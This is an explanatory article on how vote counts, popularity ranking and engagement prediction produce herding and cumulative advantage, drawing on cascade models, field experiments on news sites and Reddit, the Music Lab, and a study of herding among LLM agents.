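# How popularity signals and engagement ranking drive herding, polarisation and norm drift, in people and in AI agents

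## Votes, rankings and engagement explained

Popularity signals show what other people did with an item online, such as upvotes on a post, likes on a photograph or a download count beside a song. Most large platforms also use these signals to decide what visitors see first, and many tune the order to get more clicks, comments and viewing time. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have studied whether these practices change what people choose, how political groups see one another, and what a community comes to treat as normal. The same questions now apply to programs built on large language models, which increasingly work in groups where one program's output becomes part of the next one's input.

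### Feeds and recommender systems

A feed is the list of items a platform shows a visitor, usually much longer than anyone reads to the end. A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders those items. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three ways a post can reach a reader, which real platforms combine. In the subscription model, readers see what the accounts they follow publish. The network model adds resharing, so a post can spread from follower to follower well beyond its author's own audience. In the algorithmic model, the software picks the posts a reader seems most likely to respond to, and whom the reader follows hardly matters. TikTok's For You page is the well-known example of this model.

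The simplest feed is chronological, with the newest item first. The first generation of social networks worked this way, and Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* gives three reasons: the rule is easy to build, a new post is more likely to interest people than one picked at random from the archive, and users can always tell why they are seeing something. Twitter's feed was almost purely chronological until 2016. Popularity still affects a chronological feed where users can reshare, because a post that many people reshare appears in many more feeds, even without any ranking.

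The order of posts in a feed matters because people stop reading before the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so in practice the order determined which posts most people never saw.

Engagement is the recorded activity on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Platforms have larger goals, such as advertising revenue and users who come back next month, but nobody can trace next month's revenue to the decision to put one post above another this morning. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes it as a proxy for the larger goals, and the proxy can fail depending on which activity the platform counts. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread. The company then switched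 to expected watch time. Facebook said in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) that it was adding viewing time to its ranking because people wanted to see posts about serious events that they did not want to like or comment on.

### Four design choices

Public argument about "the algorithm" usually lumps together four decisions that a platform can take separately.

A platform can show a vote count without using it to rank threads, as a forum does when it lists threads by time and prints the vote total beside each one. Readers may ignore the total or treat it as social proof, meaning that they use other people's choices as a reason for their own.

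A platform can order items by the count, which is called popularity ranking. This can affect choices even if the platform hides the numbers, because people tend to pick items near the top of a list regardless of how they got there, a tendency called position bias.

It can order items by the engagement it expects them to produce. Here the software estimates, for each item, the probability of each kind of action, multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have set, and adds up the results:

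$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, p_a(u,i)$$

where $p_a(u,i)$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ will take action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. Facebook's public statements from early 2018 show the move from counts to predictions. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, wrote as head of News Feed that the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post helped to determine how high it appeared, and announced that the company would now also predict which posts a user might want to interact with. By April, in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, he was describing the whole process as an inventory of available stories, a set of signals, predictions about the individual user, and a relevancy score for each story. The weights were a matter of policy. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported from internal documents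 that Facebook adopted a score with different point values for different interactions after a decline in commenting, liking and resharing.

Finally, a platform can personalise the ranking by showing posts to different users in different orders. The essay reduces the method to one question: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Platforms judge similarity mainly by past behaviour, so two users count as similar if they engaged with mostly the same posts.

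Prediction and personalisation are separate things, though people often confuse them because the big platforms nearly always use both. A site could use prediction to rank one front page for everyone, based on how likely the average visitor is to comment on each post. A list of posts from the accounts one follows, newest first, is personalised but involves no prediction.

### Three posts, five orders

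Suppose a small forum has three posts. Post A has 40 upvotes and 2 comments. Post B is newer and has 25 upvotes and 30 comments. Post C is a minute old and has no upvotes or comments.

The same posts appear in a different order under each ranking rule. A chronological feed puts C first. If the forum ranks by upvotes, A leads with 40. If it counts each comment as five upvotes, A scores 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 and B scores 25 + 30 × 5 = 175, so B leads.

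That weighted sum still counts things that have already happened. A system that predicts engagement applies the same weights to probabilities, one reader at a time. Take two invented readers: Ana, who seldom comments and often upvotes the author of C, and Ben, who enjoys an argument. For Ana the software might put the chance of an upvote on C at 0.30 and of a comment at 0.02, which gives 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40. For Ben it might put the chance of an upvote on B at only 0.05 and of a comment at 0.15, which gives 0.80. With similar guesses for the other posts, the forum could produce any of these pages:

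| Rule | A | B | C | Order shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | – | – | – | C, B, A |
| Upvotes | 40 | 25 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Upvotes plus 5 per comment | 50 | 175 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Predicted engagement, Ana | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | C, A, B |
| Predicted engagement, Ben | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | B, A, C |

C can lead Ana's page with no votes at all, because for a new post the software relies on its content and its author until behaviour accumulates. (Real probabilities are much smaller than these. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.)

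People regularly confuse counts of actions with predictions of them. In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published more of the code behind For You, the default feed in its app (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). According to X, the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from everywhere else, and one model ranks them all by a weighted combination of predicted actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the code made with the help of an AI tool, reports that the model predicts about sixty actions per post, and that a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators minus 234. Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will take that action. The chance of a report is normally tiny, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Readers who divided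 234 by 0.5 were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. For the same reason, the ten-to-one ratio between the weights for replies and likes does not mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. The figures are also a snapshot, since platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* observed of an earlier release.

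In a crude model, twenty more visitors arrive at the forum, each reads only the top post, and one in four upvotes it, whatever it is. If the forum orders by upvotes, A goes from 40 to 45 upvotes. Under the comment-weighted rule, B goes from 25 to 30, and under the chronological rule, C goes from 0 to 5. The visitors and their tastes are the same in each case, but the forum ends up with a different record of what its members like. It then uses that record to arrange the page for the next visitor.

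C does worst under popularity ranking because nobody reads it, so it collects no votes and continues to go unread. Engineers know about this problem. According to JOPR, X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, which gives it some chance of an audience. Engineers also know that a post's position affects how much engagement it gets. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts, that pattern partly reflects their taste and partly reflects where the posts stood, and the software has to estimate how much of each.

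### Agents that receive the feed as text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of writing to produce text in response to text. A language-model agent combines such a model with ordinary code that lets it act. The code sends the model a written description of a situation and turns the model's reply into an action, such as a post, a vote or a purchase. For the forum above, the description might contain the line "Post A, 40 upvotes, 2 comments" above a line for post B. The model receives the vote count in the same string of text as the post, whereas a person sees it as a small figure on a screen and can scroll past it. A post's rank is the position of its line in the description.

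Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, built this kind of loop. Each agent received a short persona (age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music) and a list of 48 titles of newly generated songs, each with the number of times earlier agents had recommended it. The agent chose four songs by number. It was then shown the lyrics of those four, with the counts again, and answered yes or no to recommending each. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The agents exchanged no messages and shared no history, so they could learn about each other only from the counts and the order of the list.

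The experiment also separates showing the counts from ranking titles by them. In some of the parallel populations ("worlds"), agents saw the counts but got the titles in random order. In others, the titles were ranked by count, and agents were told this in the prompt. Each model also had one world with random order and no counts.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents favour the top of a list as people do. In the simulated social media feed of *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of the agents' engagements fell on the first three positions when the researchers did not intervene. People also favour the top, but the cause may differ. They scan a feed from the top, whereas an agent receives the entire feed as input, and language models are known to use long inputs unevenly. When Hashemi and colleagues had agents choose from the randomly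 ordered list without counts, most of the 13 models picked about equally from all 48 places, and only two smaller ones modestly favoured the top. Reacting to a feed and choosing four titles are different tasks, so the two results need not conflict, but a position effect found in one set-up may not hold in another.

### Three outcomes and the trouble with correlation

Researchers have linked popularity signals and engagement ranking to herding, polarisation and norm drift. People herd when they follow others' choices but would have chosen differently on their own. Political groups polarise when they grow apart in how they feel about each other or in what they read and watch. Norm drift is a lasting, unplanned change in what a group commonly does or approves of.

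A post can stay popular for several reasons, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Suppose the posts with the most upvotes on Monday also gain the most by Friday. The Monday counts may have persuaded people. But the posts may also have attracted votes all week because they are good or because their authors have large followings. If the forum orders posts by upvotes, the Monday leaders were also at the top from Tuesday on, and people may have chosen them for their position without looking at the counts.

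A correlation between early and later popularity can be misleading, because it can appear without any popularity signal. In the song experiment's world without counts, 1,440 agents per model received no information about one another. When the researchers split each model's agents at random into two groups of 720, the songs' shares of all recommendations were almost the same in both. If one group is labelled "early" and the other "late", early popularity predicts later popularity very well.

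To measure the effect of a popularity signal, an experimenter therefore has to vary the signal while keeping the items the same. One way is to hide the counts from a comparable population. Another is to give some items an early lead at random, so that the lead is unrelated to quality. But if the list is sorted by popularity, changing an item's count also changes its position. Separating the two effects requires another group of people or agents who see the counts in a shuffled list.

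## Herding and how experiments detect it

Whether someone has herded depends on what they would have chosen alone, which nobody can observe directly. Once a reader has seen that a post has 40 upvotes, we can't find out how they would have voted without seeing the number. Asking them isn't much help, because people may not notice social influence on their votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a survey in which users of Reddit, a large forum site, said that such influence had little effect on how they voted.

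Researchers detect herding by comparing groups. Suppose 100 people choose between two songs with the popularity counts visible, and 70 choose the leader. Another 100, assigned at random, choose without counts, and 50 pick the same song. The counts produced 20 extra choices, although nobody can say which of the 70 people made them. The counts may also have influenced more than 20 people. If 25 people chose the song because it was leading and five avoided it for the same reason, the difference would still be 20.

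### Other reasons people choose alike

The most common alternative explanation is shared taste, since friends tend to like the same things before either sees what the other is doing. Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds*, tried to remove this effect from data on several social networks. They compared each user's activity with that of friends, whose actions appeared in the user's feed, and with that of strangers who had similar preferences. They attributed the overlap with strangers to taste and the additional overlap with friends to copying. By this estimate, copying made up less than 1% of all actions in every network, and estimates that ignored shared taste were too high, often by a lot. The method assumes that the strangers resemble the user as closely as the friends do. If friends share tastes that the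 data don't record, even the low estimate is too high. The study covers only copying from friends' activity in a feed, so it doesn't measure how people react to a vote total.

People may also agree because they have the same evidence. If two customers give a phone one star after reading about the same safety recall, neither has copied the other. A randomised experiment accounts for this because people who are shown the ratings are as likely to have read about the recall as people who aren't.

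Pressure to conform is harder to rule out. An employee who privately dislikes a proposal may vote for it because colleagues are watching. A simple comparison between visible and hidden votes groups this employee with people who were persuaded by their colleagues' choices, since both would have voted differently alone. To separate the two, an experimenter can show everyone the running total but let some people vote in secret. If only the public voters follow the total, they are probably responding to the audience. People may also choose alike because an option becomes more useful as others adopt it, as with a messaging app.

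### Two forums with the same scores

Final scores alone don't show whether a forum's members herded. The same 50 posts could end up with identical scores on two forums, even if members of one saw the running totals and largely followed them, while members of the other couldn't see the totals and happened to agree.

The order of the votes is at best a clue to whether members copy each other. If they do, votes should become more uniform as the totals grow. But the same pattern could appear if the most careful readers vote early and the casual ones late, or if a newspaper publishes a review on the second day.

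Running both forums again with new members would be more informative. Roughly the same posts should win in the forum where people judged independently, while a few early votes could put different posts ahead in the one where they copied each other. The Music Lab, an experiment with parallel online song markets, used this design.

Experimenters who can't restart a forum can still hide the vote totals from randomly chosen members or give randomly chosen posts an extra vote. Without random assignment, the results are harder to interpret. Glenski and Weninger describe a study in which Wu and Huberman compared a platform that showed earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns where the ratings were hidden, but tended to end up either neutral or strongly one-sided where they were visible. This is consistent with users copying earlier ratings,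 but two platforms can differ in many other ways, including who uses them.

### How a cascade forms

Two economics papers showed that people can herd even if they all reason perfectly and don't care about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on their own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result.

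Suppose people in a long queue must each choose between restaurants A and B. One is better, but at first nobody has any reason to favour either. Each person then gets one private piece of evidence, such as a friend's remark, which points to the better restaurant two times in three. People can see what everyone ahead of them chose, but not why. If the evidence they can work out is evenly balanced, they follow their own.

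Carla is at the front, and her evidence favours A, so she chooses A. Everyone behind her can infer what her evidence was.

Dev is next. If his evidence also favours A, he chooses A. If it favours B, he has one piece of evidence on each side, so he goes with his own and chooses B. The people behind him can therefore work out his evidence from his choice.

Then comes Ema. If Carla and Dev disagreed, their evidence cancels out and she is in the position Carla was in. If both chose A, she knows of two pieces of evidence for A. Even if her own favours B, the odds are still two to one for A:

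$$2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$$

Ema therefore chooses A whatever her own evidence is. The next person knows this and learns nothing from her choice, so they are in the same position she was. They also choose A, and so does everyone after them.

The probabilities are easy to work out. The people at the front both have correct evidence with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both have misleading evidence with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is (4/9)⁵, or about 1.7%, and it keeps shrinking. When a cascade does begin, the chance that it is wrong is

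$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

That figure stays the same however many people join. (Bikhchandani and colleagues have people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. Choices then reveal less, and with the same quality of evidence two cascades in seven are wrong.)

The result is very different if people can see the earlier evidence as well as the earlier choices. The table gives the chance that a person at each place in the queue chooses the worse restaurant.

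| Place in the queue | Sees earlier choices | Sees all earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 11 | 20% | 12% |
| 21 | 20% | 6% |
| 101 | 20% | 0.03% |

Once a cascade begins, people keep receiving evidence, but their choices no longer reveal it. If everyone's evidence were public, contrary evidence would build up and outweigh a bad start. Banerjee gives an extreme example with two restaurants, where A starts with a 51% chance of being better than B. Of 100 people, 99 have evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first person's, so A's small initial advantage decides the choice. Everyone eats at A, although the combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

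A cascade is also easy to break. In the queue, it depends on only two people's evidence, even if a thousand have joined. Suppose a newspaper then publishes one piece of evidence for B that is as reliable as each person's own. The next person who also has evidence for B finds two pieces on each side and chooses B. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity caused by punishment or a wish to fit in, which gets stronger as more people join. Weak new information could therefore help tell the causes apart, since it should reverse a cascade but have little effect on people who fear punishment.

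The example only partly fits voting on a forum. A vote total can replace the queue, because a person in the model only needs to know how far one option is ahead. But voters on a forum can stay silent, they gain little by being right, and their tastes differ, so there may be no single option that is better for everyone. The result also depends on people choosing between two options, which reveals little about what each person knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee (1991) that behaviour generally converges on the correct action if people can choose from a continuous range.

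Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, found that when people saw one another's numerical estimates, the spread of the estimates narrowed but the group became no more accurate. Suppose four people guess 60, 90, 110 and 160 when the true value is 150. After seeing one another's answers, they might move to 95, 102, 108 and 115. The average is 105 both times, but the true value now lies outside the range of guesses, and anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be much too confident.

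### Random votes on a news site

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a working news site where users posted links, commented on them and voted comments up or down. MIT News reports that the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons.

The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave each new comment an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received a false up-vote, 1,942 received a false down-vote, and the other 95,290 served as the control group. The researchers used more up-votes than down-votes to match the usual ratio on the site. UPI (2013) reports a total of more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings.

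The next person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than someone viewing a control comment. This increase is relative, so if five in every 100 viewers would normally have voted a comment up, the false vote would have raised that to between six and seven. The effect lasted, and comments given a false up-vote finished with ratings 25% higher on average than control comments.

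The researchers assigned the votes at random, so the comments that got a false up-vote were no better on average than the others. The site also ordered comments by time, so an extra vote did not move a comment up the page. The 32% therefore comes from people seeing the vote. The absolute gain was small. The figures work out at about three ratings per comment, so a 25% higher final rating meant less than one extra point for an average comment.

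False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Comments that received one attracted more down-votes, but also additional up-votes that offset them. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to "correct" a negative vote. By contrast, readers down-voted comments given a false up-vote about as often as the control comments, according to a passage of the article quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about the experiment.

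### Changed opinions and extra voters

A comment's score can rise because of a change in what people think or a change in who votes. Suppose 100 people read a comment and ten vote, eight up and two down, for a score of 6. If a false up-vote makes the comment look better and one of the critics votes up instead, the score rises to 8. If the false vote only draws attention, so that 15 people vote in the same proportions, 12 up and three down, the score rises to 9 although nobody's opinion has changed.

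Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes how he and his co-authors tried to tell whether a false up-vote changed people's opinions or mainly drew votes from people who up-vote readily anyway. They followed the same users across many comments and found little evidence that it mainly drew in these readier voters. But false votes did change the proportion of up-votes within groups of users, which points to a change of opinion. Taylor concludes that opinion change was at least one significant part of the effect.

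Turnout also rose after both false up-votes and false down-votes, which helps to explain why their results were so different. Users of the site tended to vote up, so higher turnout would raise the score, adding to the effect of a false up-vote and working against a false down-vote. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site had a general positive bias, and wondered whether that bias was peculiar to the site. The rise in turnout also means that the 25% can't all count as changed judgement, since some of the extra up-votes may have come from people who would have liked the comment anyway but would not have bothered to vote.

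Herding also varied by topic. The researchers found it for politics, culture and society, and business, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew O. Jackson asked whether the difference had to do with how subjective or emotional the issues were, but the experiment can't answer that. It may have missed herding in some topics because the samples were small. The 4,049 up-voted comments average fewer than 600 for each of the seven topics.

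Positive herding also depended on whether people on the site were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Watts attributed the correction of false down-votes to friends "stepping in". If so, part of that correction came from loyalty and might not happen on a site without friendships.

### The same experiment on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger were able to test that on Reddit because its users are mostly strangers to one another. They ran two experiments there between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes a program picked a new post, assigned it at random to an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, and cast any vote after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. They did this with 93,019 posts. A separate program did the same with comments. The paper's table of sample sizes lists 96,486 comments, but its introduction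 gives 128,316.

| Experiment | How the site ordered items | After a false up-vote | After a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | By time | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | By votes | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | By votes, within each thread | No significant rise in the average | 37% lower |

The finding that an early up-vote raises the final score held up for posts. Up-votes had little effect on comments, but down-votes lowered their scores lastingly. This is almost the reverse of what the earlier experiment found, even though comments match that experiment more closely than posts do.

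The result for up-voted comments is less clear than it looks, because a few Reddit comments get very high scores and most get no votes, which makes averages unreliable. Tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did find a difference between up-voted and untreated comments.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from ranking. On Reddit, an up-vote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and since most votes on the site are up-votes, the post collects more of them. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to this extra visibility. A down-vote on a comment can have the opposite effect. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread one down-vote could be enough to hide a new comment from readers who would have corrected the vote.

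Glenski and Weninger call these results herding effects, but most of the gain for posts may not be herding as defined here. A reader who finds a post because it is near the top, and votes for it because it is good, has not deferred to anyone. The Reddit experiments are strong evidence that an early vote can change a post's final score, but much weaker evidence that it changes anyone's judgement.

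In *Bayesian Social Influence in the Online Realm*, Grabowicz, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2015) studied judgement by asking people for their opinions instead of counting votes. They built working copies of YouTube and Vimeo pages and paid people to watch videos on them. In one experiment, 1,116 participants watched eight videos on pages where the researchers had changed the comments, the view and like counters, or both. Participants who saw mostly positive comments liked a video more, and those who saw mostly negative ones liked it less. Changing only the counters had no significant effect.

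This does not contradict the experiment on the news site. Someone who has just watched a whole video already has a lot of evidence about it, and a comment can give reasons, which a vote count can't. The participants also gave their opinions in a survey, whereas the news site recorded votes, which depend on whether people bother to vote. But a rise in votes after a rise in the count is not enough to show that people like the item more.

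### When copying is reasonable

Copying is often sensible because other people's choices contain information. In the restaurant queue, a person who joins a cascade is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for a person who ignores everyone else.

Ema gains by following Carla and Dev, but the people behind her then learn nothing from her choice, which Banerjee calls a herd externality. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first 21 people in the example had to decide alone, each would be right only 67% of the time, but everyone who could then see all 21 choices would be right about 94% of the time. Similarly, a forum that hides the votes on new posts for a while gives early voters less information so that later readers get more.

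Whether better-informed early choosers solve the problem depends on how much more they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person in the queue (the leader) has slightly better evidence than everyone else, the second should always defer, and a cascade starts at once, based on a single opinion. If the leader's evidence is slightly worse than the others', the second person acts independently and the rest of the queue has more information to use. With evidence that is right about two times in three, people far back in the queue are right about 76% of the time behind the slightly worse leader and only 67% of the time behind the slightly better one. It does make sense to follow a leader who knows far more than the others, or a crowd whose members decided separately.

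Readers usually can't tell from a vote total whether a post with 500 upvotes persuaded 500 people separately or persuaded a few whom the rest then followed. The difference matters most to people who are unsure. Grabowicz and colleagues estimated that comments influenced between 5% and 40% of viewers, depending on the video, and that these viewers had less certain opinions to begin with. Genuine comments moved their views closer to outside opinion of the video, while comments that the researchers had heavily manipulated left them further from it than they had started.

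## Popularity ranking and cumulative advantage

If a forum lists posts by time, as the news site in the single-vote experiment did, a vote total can influence only the readers who notice it. Sorting posts by vote total also influences readers who never look at the numbers, because most people start at the top and stop before the end. An upvote then makes a post look better and moves it to where more people will read it. Both effects bring in more upvotes, which push the post up again.

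Position bias can keep a post ahead even if nobody cares what other people think. Suppose a forum has two equally good posts and puts the one with more upvotes on top. Two out of three visitors read and upvote only the top post, and the rest read and upvote only the one below. The post that gets the first vote has a three in four chance of being ahead in the long run, and the winner ends up with about twice as many votes as the loser. Readers in this example have no preference between the posts, but someone who saw 200 votes against 100 might well conclude that they preferred the winner.

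### The urn model

Cumulative advantage is the process by which an item's early lead produces further gains, whatever its merit. The simplest model is an urn with one red and one blue ball, which stand for two equally good songs. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Each draw represents a listener's choice, and each choice makes the next listener more likely to choose the same song.

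The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each, so all three possible totals are equally likely.

This remains true however many balls are drawn. Every sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has the same probability, whatever the order of the colours. Multiplying that probability by the number of such sequences gives

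$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which does not depend on *k*. After 100 draws, a total of 100 reds is as likely as a total of 50, and in the long run red's share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If 100 people chose independently between two equally good songs, there would be a 96% chance that each song got between 40 and 60 choices. In the urn, that chance is 21%.

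Red's share eventually settles because each new ball makes less difference. The first draw moves the share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The colour drawn first ends up in the majority three times out of four. Someone watching a single urn could easily mistake its stable share for a lasting difference in quality.

### The Music Lab

Each real market runs only once, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed to a product's success. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use the example of Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which might suggest that its success was partly luck. But a fan could argue that the publishers misjudged what people wanted, and nobody can rerun history to check who is right.

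*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the Music Lab experiment, which ran the same music market several times. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, were offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Two experts, a student radio DJ and the website's music editor, recognised none of the bands or songs. Participants clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. They could listen to as many songs as they liked and averaged just under four, though at least half tried no more than one.

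The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 7,000 people. In each, they randomly assigned about 1,400 to a world without download counts and about 700 to each of eight worlds with counts. All counts began at zero and included only downloads by earlier participants in the same world. The researchers used the world without counts to measure each song's intrinsic appeal.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds with counts and in random order in the world without counts.

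The researchers measured inequality within each world and unpredictability across worlds. Both measures use a song's market share *m*, its fraction of all downloads in a world. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average gap between two songs' shares:

$$G=\frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i-m_j|$$

Here *S* is the number of songs. The coefficient is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song out of many has a 100% share. With four songs, shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.25, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.45.

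A song's unpredictability is the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds. If it gets 2%, 5% and 8% of downloads in three worlds, the differences are 3, 3 and 6 points, so its unpredictability is 4 points. An experiment's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs. For comparison, the researchers randomly split the people who saw no counts into two halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

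### More unequal and harder to predict

In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts. The table shows listening rates and Gini coefficients from Salganik and Watts, and correlations that Hashemi and colleagues calculated from the original data to use as a human benchmark for their AI agents.

| Worlds with counts | Random order (first experiment) | Sorted by downloads (second experiment) |
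|---|---|---|
| Chance that a participant listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance for a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a song's share and its intrinsic appeal | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between a song's share among the first 30 participants and among everyone later | 0.32 | 0.72 |

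Without counts, the Gini coefficient was about 0.19. Every sorted world was more unequal than the most unequal world in the first experiment. Unpredictability was also about 50% higher with sorting, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The last two rows of the table show how much sorting strengthened the influence of the first 30 people. Intrinsic appeal predicted later popularity much better than their choices did when the order was random, but less well than their choices did when the list was sorted.

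A song's appeal still affected its success. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but that almost any other result was possible. An urn that starts with one ball for each of 48 identical songs has an expected Gini coefficient of about 0.5, close to the average for the sorted worlds, so a market can be that unequal even when all the songs are equally appealing. But in such an urn, a song's success would be unrelated to its appeal, whereas in the sorted worlds the correlation was 0.56.

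The extra inequality may not all have come from sorting, because the second experiment also replaced the grid with a column that people had to scroll, and its participants were 74% female, compared with 36% in the first. A later run with 2,930 older and more international participants suggests that the make-up of the group mattered less than the design. They saw the sorted column, listened to about twice as many songs, and produced a similar level of inequality, but they favoured different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight sorted worlds in the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the later run.

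The experiments also can't separate the effects of the counts and the order in the sorted worlds, because no world had sorted songs with hidden counts. Position alone probably explains a good part of the result. In the second experiment's world without counts, where the order was random, Hashemi and colleagues found that people strongly favoured the top of the column. They suggest listing songs from least to most popular. People who respond to the counts would then go to the bottom of the list, while people who start at the top would choose the least popular songs.

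Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, separated the decision to listen from the decision to download. In their model of the same data, a song's popularity made people more likely to try it but had little effect on whether they downloaded it once they had heard it. On this account, most of the inequality came from which songs people tried, with little change in how they judged the music. This fits the Reddit experiments, where much of an upvote's effect on a post seemed to come from extra visibility.

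### Turning the chart upside down

The Music Lab's early leads arose by chance, and many went to good songs. To test a false lead, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the true popularity ranking of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they swapped the list positions and download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and 47th, and so on down the list. After that, new downloads changed the counts as usual.

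The reversal worked at first, and people downloaded the weaker songs more often than their appeal warranted, but the best songs then began to recover. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyses two reversed worlds with 24 swapped pairs of songs. In 20 of the pairs, the swap had given the lead to the song with less intrinsic appeal, and that false advantage shrank in all 20. Among the later half of participants after the swap, the song originally at the top got more downloads than the song originally at the bottom in both worlds, by 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the best songs' total counts had caught up.

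He also looked for recovery in the original Music Lab, where nobody had tampered with the counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' intrinsic appeal. In the random-order experiment, the rank correlation rose in all eight worlds, from 0.63 to 0.77 on average. In the sorted experiment, it rose in seven of eight, from 0.58 to 0.66. In the remaining world, one song stayed ahead of another that was the most popular in every other world. For the later half, samples of the same size from people who had seen no counts had correlations of 0.79 in the random-order experiment and 0.75 in the sorted one, so the random-order worlds had almost reached that level and the sorted ones were further below it.

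This seems to conflict with Salganik and Watts's view that a longer experiment would have given much the same results, since their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But those measures depend on each song's share of downloads, and rank correlations depend only on the order of the songs. Suppose song X is better than song Y, and gets 20% of downloads to Y's 3% in one world and 9% to Y's 5% in another. The size of X's lead is hard to predict, but X ranks higher in both worlds. There is therefore stronger evidence that popularity signals have a lasting tendency to exaggerate small differences in quality than that they lastingly reverse them.

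### When a false lead fades

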